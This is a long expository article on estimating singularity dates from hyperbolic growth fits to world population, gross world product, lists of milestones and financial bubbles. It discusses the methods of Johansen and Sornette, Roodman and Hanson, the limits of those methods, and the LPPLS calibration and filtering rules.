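Because Fieller's sets look strange, many researchers report the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which is always a finite interval. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that this can't work in general. In several problems, including inverse regression (estimating when a fitted line reaches a given height), no confidence interval can have both a finite expected length and a guaranteed chance above zero of containing the true value.

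If a method always produces a finite interval for the crossing date, nearly all of its intervals will miss the true date when the line's slope is small enough. As the slope shrinks, the true date moves further away without limit, but the data look more and more like data from a flat line, so the method produces much the same intervals as it would for a flat line. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, stress that a larger sample does not help if its size is fixed in advance.

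The theorem applies when the true slope may be arbitrarily close to zero. Even then, Fieller's interval is finite and valid when the fitted line falls steeply enough. The theorem does not apply if something other than the data excludes small slopes, such as a theory in which b·g has a known minimum, but then the latest possible date comes from the theory. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of models. He showed that it still holds if we assume only that the slope is not exactly zero, and that bootstrapping, which refits the model to resampled data, also fails if it always gives finite intervals. The same reasoning covers fits with a free b, because the curve approaches an exponential as b approaches 0 and the date recedes without limit.

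### The exponent and the date

A later singularity date can compensate for a smaller b. The growth rate is g = 1/(b·(t_c − t)), so today's rate stays the same if 1/b rises in proportion to the time left, t_c − t. Johansen and Sornette's fits to the logarithm of the world stock index show this pattern. With t_c fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060, the exponent 1/b came out as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, rising by 0.13 for each ten-year delay. Yakovenko quotes these exponents as results for world population with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, but the original table lists them for the stock index.

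Johansen and Sornette estimated the population singularity date, t_c, as one of the parameters of the fit. Their formula has an extra constant and oscillations that speed up as time approaches t_c, and they fitted it to data ending in different years.

| Data up to | Singularity date | Exponent 1/b | b | Years left at end of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 63 |
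| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 62 |

The later dates again come with larger exponents. Johansen and Sornette's main estimate was 2052 ± 10. They based it on these fits and three others that left out the earliest figures, but they excluded the fit to data up to 1970 as discrepant. The remaining seven dates run from 2043 to 2062, almost exactly the range they reported. The seven data sets share most of their points, so this range is not a confidence interval. It also excludes a second solution, in 2079, that they found with the same formula.

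Without the oscillations, Johansen and Sornette's fit gave 2078 with an exponent of 1.9, and they warned that the location of the singularity was "still not very reliable" when it came from such simple fits to very noisy data. They expected the oscillations to locate it better. Adding them did cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but the full formula has seven adjustable numbers for at most 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette regard only three of the seven as physically important, but all seven help the curve follow the points.

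### Other reasons the date moves

The latest points affect the estimated date most. If b is 1 and the singularity is in 2030, moving it by one year changes the curve's value in 2000 by about 3.3% but its value in the year 1000 by only 0.1%. For equal percentage errors, the information a point carries about the date increases with the square of this sensitivity, so the later point carries over a thousand times more. Johansen and Sornette's results fit this pattern. Dropping the first one, two or three figures from the data up to 1998 shifted the date by at most three years, while dropping the last figure shifted it by 13. Adding a single figure for October 1999 shifted it by six. The estimate is therefore vulnerable when a process begins to change, because the few points that largely determine the date are also the first to depart from the old law.

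The choice of start and end dates can matter even more. In *A world population growth model*, Taagepera (2014) fitted the growth law to population estimates from 400 to 1900 and got a singularity in 1980, with b = 1.43. Studies from 1958 to 1979, which also used twentieth-century data, got dates between 2005 and 2027, with b between 1 and 1.35. Taagepera started in 400 because the population had stayed constant for the previous four centuries. He considers the later dates overestimates because the population began to fall behind his curve after 1900. That curve gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion. But the percentage growth rate was still rising for most of the 1960s, so another researcher could just as well conclude that the twentieth-century data corrected an estimate of b that had been too high.

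Old data are another problem. The estimates that Taagepera collected range from 150 to 300 million people for the year 1 and from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE. From the year 400 onwards they stay within 13% of their average, but this agreement may be misleading, because historians borrow from one another. Johansen and Sornette say that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression model. If someone has filled the gaps with a smooth curve, a new fit will partly recover that curve.

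All the standard formulas assume that errors are independent, but in long histories an error is usually followed by another in the same direction. The population was 23% above Taagepera's curve in 1200, 11% above it in 1300 and 10% below it in 1400, after the Black Death. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred observations give only about as much information about an average as five independent ones, and the reduction is similar for a trend.

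Johansen and Sornette's fits to the Dow Jones index since 1790 show how much this can matter. Their three best solutions put the singularity in 2053, 2046 and 2067, with typical errors that differ by less than 0.3%. If the roughly 2,500 monthly prices had independent errors, 2067 would be about 700 times less likely than 2053. With a correlation of 0.9 they are worth about 130 independent errors, and 2067 is 70% as likely as 2053. (The true correlation between months is probably higher still.)

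Least squares also treats a plague as a measurement error, which assumes that the population returns to the curve afterward. Under the growth law, the population stays below the curve, and the singularity moves to a later date.

An adjustable constant, or offset, gives the curve yet more freedom:

x = A + K/(t_c − t)^(1/b)

With an offset A, only the part of x above A follows the growth law. Suppose x is 100 and gains 10 a year, with b at 0.4. Without an offset, the singularity is 25 years away. If A is 50, the growing part is 50, its growth rate is 20%, and the singularity is 12.5 years away. If A is −100, the growing part is 200, its growth rate is 5%, and the singularity is 50 years away. An offset can be reasonable, since other influences may dominate far from the singularity, but changes in A and b can have similar effects on the fit to the early data. For the Dow Jones, Johansen and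 Sornette found an exponent of 0.86 with no offset and the date fixed at 2060. When they fitted both the offset and the date, the exponent fell to 0.27 and the date moved to 2068.

### What "± 5 years" leaves out

A published margin of error, such as the 5.5 years that von Foerster and his colleagues gave in 1960, describes how far random errors could move the date if the formula is right. It doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong.

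Taagepera's paper shows how large that omission can be. Besides the plain growth law, he fitted a modified version with five constants, in which the population accelerates and then levels off at 10.2 billion. Before 1900, the two curves never differ by more than 0.8%, while historians' estimates for 1900 range from 1.56 to 1.68 billion, a spread of about 7%. So nobody in 1900 could have told from the population figures whether the curve was heading for infinity in 1980 or for a plateau. The modified formula still contains the date 1980, which Taagepera found hard to shift "even by a single year" without spoiling the fit, but it gives a population of 4.4 billion for that date instead of infinity.

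Averaging over several formulas would account for some of this uncertainty. But some of the formulas have no singularity, so the result can't be expressed only as a wider range of dates. Someone who gives those formulas a 30% chance of being right can be at most 70% confident that a singularity will fall within any range of dates.

### Checking a date

Refitting the curve on truncated data, as if the analysis had taken place ten or twenty years earlier, can expose a weak date. If growth is hyperbolic, the date should stay roughly the same. If growth is exponential and the time left is repeatedly calculated as 1/(b·g) with the same b, the time left stays constant and the date recedes by a year every year. In Johansen and Sornette's population fits, the singularity was 64 years away with data up to 1970 and 62 years away with data up to October 1999, so just under 30 years of additional data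 moved the date back by 28 years. A researcher should also compare each truncated fit with the points it left out, since fits that share most of their data tend to agree anyway.

The curve should also be compared with other curves using the same error measure, because the choice of measure can change which one fits best. Suppose curve A is 50 million people too low in the year 1000 and exact in 2000, while curve B is exact in 1000 and 100 million too low in 2000. A has the smaller error in people, but B has the smaller percentage error, 1.7% against 17%. Comparing a hyperbola scored in logarithms with an exponential scored in the original units is therefore meaningless.

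The hyperbola can always fit past data at least as well as the exponential, because it has one more adjustable parameter and includes the exponential as the limit b = 0. A fair test has to penalise the extra parameter or compare predictions for data that neither curve was fitted to. Among S-shaped curves, the ordinary logistic is a weak alternative because its percentage growth rate falls from the start, so it cannot match a period in which that rate rises. A curve like Taagepera's, whose percentage growth rate rises before the curve levels off, is a stronger alternative.

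The likelihood profile over t_c should have a peak, falling below the cutoff on both sides. If the likelihood is still rising at the end of the grid, the "best" date is just the last one tested. There may also be more than one peak. Filimonov and colleagues fitted Sornette's bubble formula to Shanghai share prices up to 12 June 2015, the day the market reached its high. The best date was in early July, but 18 June had a relative likelihood of 0.64, too high to dismiss, and was closer to the turning point.

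As t_c moves into the distant future, the best-fitting b shrinks towards 0 and the curve becomes exponential, so the late end of the profile gives the likelihood of plain exponential growth relative to the best-fitting singularity. If that relative likelihood stays above the cutoff, the date has no upper limit, even when the profile has a clear peak.

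## What dates does the long history of output and technology give?

World population stopped following its accelerating curve when richer people began to have fewer children. World output might still follow such a curve, since a richer world can spend more on machines, schools and research. Several researchers have therefore looked for a singularity in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and their dates range from 2004 to 2073. Others have looked for one in lists of major events in the history of life and technology, and their dates are 2027 and 2029.

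### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed accelerating population growth to cooperation but did not explain in detail how cooperation raised the growth rate. The economist Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) explains that the mechanism combines two claims, that a larger population has more ideas and that in a poor world the population can grow only if technology improves.

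A simple version starts with food. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If A is the level of technology and P the population, then

output = A·P^α

with α between 0 and 1. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, until the larger population brings it back down. Output per person, A·P^(α−1), therefore stays constant in the long run, which means that P^(1−α) rises in proportion to A. With α at ⅔, P is proportional to A³, and technology that is 1% better ends up feeding about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

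Now suppose everyone is equally likely to make a discovery, and everyone can use it once it is made. Technology then grows at a rate of c·P, where c is a constant, and population grows at a rate of c·P/(1−α), which is the growth law with b = 1.

The result needs both assumptions. If the number of inventors never changed, technology and population would grow exponentially. If better technology made people richer instead of more numerous, there would be no extra inventors. The curve can still have a singularity if ideas get harder to find. For example, if α is ⅔ and each doubling of technology halves the percentage improvement that a given number of people can make, b falls from 1 to ⅔.

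Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer's regression on data up to 1960 gave a b of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve fitted to the world total, because it uses several histories instead of one. The assumption about food has separate support from Ashraf and Galor (2011), who compared countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* and found that better technology before industrialisation eventually led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

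### Adding chance to the growth law

Roodman applied the growth law to GWP. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Unlike least squares, his model gives a plague a lasting effect, because the smaller economy then grows more slowly. Informally, the model is

growth rate = s·Y^b + δ + random shock

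where Y is GWP, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the wearing-out of capital. In his preferred fit δ is almost zero, so feedback and chance do nearly all the work.

The effect of chance is easiest to see in 1/Y^b. Without shocks, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_c. Random shocks make the path jagged, though it still drifts downwards, and the singularity comes when it first touches zero. Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that 1/Y^b follows a process familiar from finance, which has an exact formula for the probability of touching zero by any given date. But this choice makes b also determine how the shocks change as the economy grows, so the model may give a wrong estimate of how random economic history was.

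The preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman plots 20 runs of the fitted model that start in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. When the model starts from the GWP of 2019, the median explosion year is 2047. With the best-fitting parameters, Roodman's formula gives a 90% chance of an explosion between about 2039 and 2059. That range accounts only for future shocks. Errors in the parameters could move the median by 16 years in either direction (a 95% margin).

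Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make the infinity avoidable, and in principle it can. When he fitted the model to a million years of data, including yearly figures, only about 2% of histories starting from the tiny economy of one million BCE exploded. But for histories starting from the GWP of 2019, the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69 under the preferred fit. That figure assumes the formula is right, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be in an explosion.

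The date depends heavily on which data go into the fit.

| Data | b | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
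| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |

Roodman prefers one figure per decade because yearly data contain short booms and slumps, which can hide the long-run feedback. This choice is reasonable, but it moves the predicted date by 26 years even though it affects only the last 70 years of a 12,000-year record.

The dates for population, output per person and GWP can't all be right. GWP is population multiplied by output per person, so if output per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would too. Roodman considers the model less suitable for population and output per person than for GWP. Population doesn't grow by reinvesting population alone, and output per person depends on both output and the number of people.

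### Predicting figures the model had not seen

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. This test is weaker than it sounds because Roodman chose the parameters to fit that same record. The simulated histories also take off thousands of years apart, so actual GWP could be far from the median and still fall within the middle percentiles.

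In a harder test, he took each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, fitted the model only to earlier data, and compared its predictions with actual GWP. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions made from data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four results since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly, without runs of high or low values. Growth accelerated more during industrialisation than the model can easily explain, and in recent decades it has not accelerated as the model predicts.

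The slowdown has already moved the date later. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047, almost as far as exponential growth would have moved it. When he used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of early output instead, again with data ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

### How much can the ancient data show?

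Nobody measured output or counted the world's people for most of the period that these models cover. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not previously analysed. He concluded that very little evidence supports hyperbolic growth before the modern era, and that the best-grounded datasets are, if anything, slightly at odds with it.

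Roodman's population figures show how fragile the evidence for acceleration is. They rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so average growth clearly accelerated, from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.064% after it. But if the population in the year 1 was 252 million, which is 50% higher but still within the range of published estimates, growth slowed from 0.041% to 0.037%.

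Roodman had checked whether errors of this kind matter. He divided the oldest GWP figures by 2.7 and more recent ones by progressively less, then multiplied them by the same factors instead. The estimate of b moved only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2050 and 2043. So the date is not very sensitive to errors that are all in the same direction. But these changes keep the series smooth, so the check doesn't cover the possibility that growth before 1500 came in bursts, or didn't accelerate at all, and that somebody filled the gaps with a rising curve.

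Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel mostly asks whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means b = 1. A singularity only requires b to be above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is well below 1. Roodman is right, so much of Garfinkel's evidence against Kremer does not refute Roodman's model. But when Garfinkel fitted the growth law to population data ending in 1700, he got a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth, so the older data alone, even taken at face value, do not establish that b was above 0.

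Everyone in the debate accepts that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution. They disagree about whether the speedup continued an older trend or was a single jump from one regime to another. Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects a constant growth rate throughout history, but Garfinkel points out that he isn't arguing for a constant rate. Constant growth would also fit badly to a record with one large jump, and fitting the growth law to that record would give a positive b.

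Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Garfinkel's post that discarding the unreliable figures removes evidence on both sides. The smooth-acceleration model loses some support, but it no longer has to explain growth between the years 1 and 1500, which it fits especially poorly. Christiano also argued that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks much more like continuous acceleration than a switch between fixed rates. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not follow any neat curve. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

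### A few jumps instead of a curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models a history of jumps, in which the economy passes through a series of growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest, and eventually dominates.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
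| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model allows a transition to be sharp or gradual. The switch to farming was fairly sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The switch to industry has been slow because industry and farming helped each other, and it was only half complete in 2020, more than two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began.

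These three modes fit two million years of GWP estimates with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, several more than a hyperbola, so it can place its jumps wherever the data happen to bend.

A sum of exponentials is finite on every date, so no curve of this type has a singularity. But Hanson's forecast is hardly less extreme than Roodman's. Industry grows about 144 times as fast as farming did. If the next mode is faster by the same factor, its doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 144, or a little over two weeks. If such jumps continued forever and each mode lasted for a similar number of doublings, all the modes would fit into a finite time, and there would be a singularity after all. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect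 an endless series of jumps but sees no reason to rule out one more.

Hanson is much less sure when the next transition would come. If industry lasts for as many doublings of GWP as an earlier mode did, the transition should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the growth of animal brains gives 2072, and another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. All these dates rest on two or three past transitions. When he refitted his model to data ending in 1900, the doubling time for industry stayed almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the start of industry's dominance moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

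### Singularities from lists of milestones

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a chart of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, which arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. One version uses data from Theodore Modis, who had listed 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently drew up a similar list, beginning with the origin of life.

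Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the gaps between milestones into rates. A gap of 1,000 years, for instance, is a rate of one-thousandth of a milestone per year. For Modis's list, the best-fitting curve was

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

where t is the calendar year. Panov's list gave a singularity in 2027, with 1.886 on top and an exponent of 1.01. The exponent is 1/b, so b is almost exactly 1 in both cases. Kurzweil had described the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev shows that the points on his chart follow a hyperbola.

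Each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Modis and Panov used none of the same sources and chose many different events, yet the dates from their lists are two years apart and close to von Foerster's 2026. Korotayev finds this agreement striking and takes it as evidence that a simple law has governed the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years.

The way people choose milestones could produce the same curve. Suppose someone chooses one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to 10. The gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000 years, 9,000 years and so on, each 90% of the time from its first milestone to the present. The rate of milestones is then 1.11 divided by the number of years before the present, which is a perfect hyperbola with b = 1 and a singularity today. Any set of events would give this curve if the list-maker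 chose about the same number from each tenfold stretch of time.

Modis's list comes close to this pattern. From 10 billion years ago to 100 years ago, each tenfold span contains two to four milestones, such as four between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago and three between 1,000 and 100 years ago. One reason is that Modis combined events more freely the older they were. Modis counts the first vertebrates, land plants, trees and reptiles as a single milestone, although tens of millions of years separate some of them, but counts the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, about three centuries apart, as two.

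People may well choose events this way because they know and care more about the recent past. If so, two authors who wrote at about the same time could pick different events from different books and still agree on the date. Modis and Panov both published in the early 2000s. Someone who chose events the same way in 1800 would have found a singularity in the early nineteenth century.

The close fit adds little support for the date either. The gaps in Modis's list shrink from 6 billion years to 45 years, and on that scale moving the singularity by a century visibly affects only the last few points. Some of the acceleration is surely real, because population and output sped up too, and cultures can change faster than genes. But a list of milestones can measure that acceleration only if its maker has a rule for choosing them that works equally well for biological and technological events.

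Korotayev reads the date as an inflection point, after which he expects the pace of change to begin to slow rather than explode.

### A nearby date and growth of 3%

Korotayev's curve for Modis's list implies about one milestone a year at the end of 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the first flowering plants. The curve for Panov's list reaches an infinite rate in 2027. These curves are hard to refute even now, because without a rule for counting milestones, nobody can say whether the past year contained one.

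Growth rates offer a clearer test. Kremer's law fails it because population growth has slowed since the 1960s instead of speeding up. Hanson's model does better but still predicts too much growth. In the model, industry and farming contribute equally to growth in 2020, so the growth rate is the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year, and it rises afterward. The world economy actually grows by about 3% a year.

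Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without directly using its recent growth rate. Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the model therefore predicted growth of about 7% for 2020, even after fitting the data up to 2019. Slow growth since then has changed its forecast very little. If GWP has grown by 3% a year since 2019, the same parameters now give a median date of about 2051 and growth of about 8% this year, which would be a sudden return to a trend that the economy left decades ago.

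Starting from the actual growth rate gives a much later date. The time left is 1/(b·g), so with b at 0.55 and growth g at 3%, the singularity is 61 years away, in the late 2080s. Davidson made a similar adjustment within Roodman's model, which originally gave a median of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth. When he forced the model's 2020 growth down to 3.5%, roughly the recent world average, the median moved to about 2075. With 2%, closer to the growth of the richest economies, it moved to 2110 or later. He gave the adjusted models more weight for the next few decades, but didn't claim that they were better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

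The difference is so large because hyperbolic growth spends the most time in its early, slow phase. With b at 0.55, an economy growing at 2% is 91 years from its singularity, and one growing at 7% is 26 years away. Assuming 7% growth in 2020 rather than 2% therefore makes the date 65 years earlier.

Davidson's main objection is that the old feedback, in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, broke down in the late nineteenth century, well before Alexander's date of 1960. Economists can explain the steady growth since then by a rising number of researchers, which offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On that account, growth should slow as the population levels off.

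Davidson also thinks that advanced AI could restore the feedback, and that Roodman's model usefully shows that growth could then accelerate dramatically. But the model assumes that the feedback already operates, so it can't predict when AI will restore it. The past strength of the feedback also doesn't show how strong it would be with AI, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, and we can't learn from the history of farming how hard it is to make an AI system cleverer.

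## How does Sornette's method date the end of a financial bubble?

Asset-price bubbles usually end within a few years, so a singularity date fitted to one can be checked much sooner than a date for the world economy, which takes decades to test. The physicist Didier Sornette, who had earlier studied how materials break, has been fitting singularities to bubbles since the 1990s. Economists tend to define a bubble as a price that has risen above an asset's fundamental value, but Filimonov and Sornette (2011) point out in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* that this value is very hard to estimate. Sornette instead defines a bubble as a temporary period of faster-than-exponential growth in the price, which requires only price data.

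### Why a risky price has to rise faster

*Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) proposes that imitation explains why many traders sell at the same moment in a crash, even though they mostly don't know one another, have no leader and disagree on ordinary days. In this theory, each trader follows the opinions of a few friends and colleagues but also has private reasons to buy or sell. While the private reasons dominate, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As imitation gets stronger, groups of like-minded traders grow, and at a critical strength a single opinion can spread through the entire market and lead many traders to sell at once.

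The model expresses the danger as a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per day that the market will crash if it hasn't crashed yet. In the simplest version, h follows the growth law:

dh/dt = a·h^(1+b)

Here b is roughly the number of other traders who influence a typical trader. The risk therefore has a singularity,

h = H/(t_c − t)^(1/b)

where H is a constant.

To get from the risk to the price, suppose that a crash would take 25% off the price and has a 0.4% chance of happening tomorrow. The expected loss is 0.1%, so people will hold the asset only if they expect it to gain 0.1% on a day without a crash. If the chance of a crash doubles, so does the gain they need. With κ for the fraction of the price lost in a crash,

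growth rate before the crash = κ·h

The gains then exactly offset the expected loss, and nobody can profit on average by buying or selling. Adding up the growth between now and t_c gives the expected log price for as long as there is no crash:

log p = A + B·(t_c − t)^m

A is the log price at t_c, m is 1 − 1/b, and B is −κ·H/m, which is negative.

The exponent m has to lie between 0 and 1. At 0 or below, the price would be infinite at t_c, and above 1 its growth would slow down instead of speeding up. In between, the log price reaches a finite value at t_c and only its growth rate becomes infinite. This requires b to be above 1, so a typical trader must listen to more than one other person. (With b = 1, the price's growth rate would be a simple hyperbola, as in the growth law, and the price would become infinite. With stronger feedback, the growth is so concentrated near t_c that its total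 stays finite.)

### What t_c means

Suppose that m is ½, B is −0.04 and the price at t_c is 200, with time in days. The log price is then log 200 minus 0.04 times the square root of the days left. If a crash would take 25% off the price, the bubble develops like this:

| Days left | Price | Growth per day | Chance of a crash per day | Chance of getting this far without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
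| 400 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 134 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 164 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 4 | 185 | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| 1 | 192 | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| 0 | 200 | infinite | infinite | 4% |

Although the growth rate goes to infinity, the price gains only 4% on the last day.

Johansen and colleagues describe t_c as the most probable time of the crash. In the example, a crash is most likely on the last day, with a 0.7% chance as seen from the start, compared with 0.4% for the first day. But four out of five such bubbles crash more than 100 days before t_c. About 4% reach t_c without crashing, and the model doesn't describe what happens to them after that. The theory requires this possibility, because if a crash before t_c were certain, rational holders would sell early and the bubble could not form.

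The paper says that a crash could come before t_c, "even though this is not very likely". Its own equations imply otherwise for any bubble with a large rise still ahead. They give the chance of reaching t_c as

(today's price ÷ price at t_c)^(1/κ)

If the price more than doubles by the fitted date, t_c, the model's chance of getting there without a crash is below one half, even if a crash would wipe out the entire price. The model ignores interest and risk aversion, and if investors demand extra return for taking risks, the same price rise implies somewhat rarer crashes. Still, t_c is closer to the latest date the bubble could end than to a forecast of the crash, so Johansen and colleagues expect fitted dates to fall somewhat after the actual crashes.

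### Oscillations that speed up

Real prices don't rise smoothly. The full formula, called the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, adds an oscillation:

log p = A + B·(t_c − t)^m + C·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·log(t_c − t) − φ)

It has seven adjustable numbers.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | the date on which the expected growth rate becomes infinite |
| m | how evenly the rise is spread over time (near 0, most of it comes just before t_c) |
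| A | the log price at t_c |
| B | the size of the rise still to come, negative in a bubble |
| C | the size of the oscillations |
| ω | how quickly one oscillation follows another |
| φ | the point the oscillation has reached in its cycle |

"Log-periodic" means that the cycles are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left before t_c. A new cycle begins whenever the time left has shrunk by a factor of e^(2π/ω). If ω is 9.06, the factor is 2, so the price might run ahead of its trend 400, 200, 100 and 50 days before t_c. The gaps between these spurts keep halving and add up to a finite total, like the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola. Anyone who had seen the first three spurts, 200 and then 100 days apart, could work out that 100 days remained.

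The oscillations matter greatly for the date. Johansen and colleagues found the smooth curve very hard to distinguish from exponential growth over a few years of noisy prices, so they did all their empirical work with the versions that oscillate.

Whether the theory produces oscillations depends on who imitates whom. When Johansen and colleagues placed the traders on a grid, with four neighbours each, they got a smooth curve. They got oscillations when they started with two linked traders, replaced the link with a diamond that had new traders at its other two corners, then replaced each side of the diamond with a smaller diamond, and so on. In this network most traders have two neighbours and a few have very many, somewhat like small investors and pension funds. The network looks the same only when magnified by certain fixed factors, which give rise to the oscillations.

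The oscillations also have to be small. If they are too large, the expected price falls at certain times, which would require a negative chance of a crash. Graf von Bothmer and Meister (2003), in *Predicting critical crashes?*, derived the limit. Ignoring the signs of B and C, it is

C·√(m² + ω²) ≤ B·m

In the example, C can be at most 0.0022. At that value, the oscillation moves the price by about 4% with 400 days left and by 1% with 25 days left. A share index that moves randomly by 1% a day typically wanders 4% in 16 trading days, so chance can easily hide or imitate such oscillations. Johansen and colleagues fitted a longer version of the formula to 1,000 artificial price series, each 400 weeks long, generated by a standard random model of volatile markets. In 66 of them, the best fit had parameters in the same range as the fits before real crashes, although only two of the 66 looked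 much like 1929 or 1987.

### Fitting the formula to prices

To date the end of a bubble, an analyst picks a window of daily prices ending today and fits the formula to their logarithms by least squares. For any given t_c, m, ω and φ, the best values of A, B and C come from three linear equations, so a computer only has to search through combinations of the other four. The search used to be unreliable because many combinations fit better than similar ones without being the best overall.

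Filimonov and Sornette removed most of these false solutions with a piece of school trigonometry. Since cos(x − φ) equals cos φ·cos x + sin φ·sin x, they replaced C and φ with two new numbers, C₁ = C·cos φ and C₂ = C·sin φ. The formula becomes

log p = A + (t_c − t)^m·[B + C₁·cos(ω·log(t_c − t)) + C₂·sin(ω·log(t_c − t))]

Four of the seven numbers now come from linear equations, so the computer searches only for t_c, m and ω. In six-month windows of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011, Filimonov and Sornette never found more than three competing solutions, and most windows that looked like bubbles had just one. Researchers still use the scheme, for example on Iranian share prices in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025).

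Even with an easier search, the fitted pattern may not be real. Filimonov and Sornette warn that the procedure always produces some result, and they quote John von Neumann's joke, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant". To guard against this, they discard every fit whose parameters fall outside certain limits.

### Which fits count

Some of these filters follow from the theory, such as the requirement that B be negative. Others come from past experience. Filimonov and Sornette accept an m between 0.1 and 0.9 and an ω between 6 and 13, based on fits to historical bubbles. In those fits, according to Filimonov and colleagues, m was about 0.33 ± 0.18 and ω about 6.35 ± 1.55, both with roughly normal distributions. This implies that about 40% of those bubbles had an ω below 6, so the filter would reject them. Filimonov and colleagues explain that analysts deliberately raise the lower limit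 because a slow "oscillation" may only be part of the trend, which is a sensible reason.

The limits also vary from paper to paper. The ratio B·m/(C·ω), known as damping, must be at least about 1 (again ignoring signs) to keep the chance of a crash from going negative. Filimonov and colleagues accept values down to 0.8, arguing that real crashes take weeks or months, not an instant. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette accept damping down to 0.5 and any ω from 4 to 25 in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018).

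Gerlach and colleagues also require at least 2.5 oscillations within the window, unless the oscillations are very small. The bubble in the example, with an ω of 9.06 and a window that starts 400 days before t_c, would meet this condition only in the last 71 days before t_c. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) uses the same threshold of 2.5, but its formula counts half-oscillations, so the same bubble would meet the condition 168 days before t_c.

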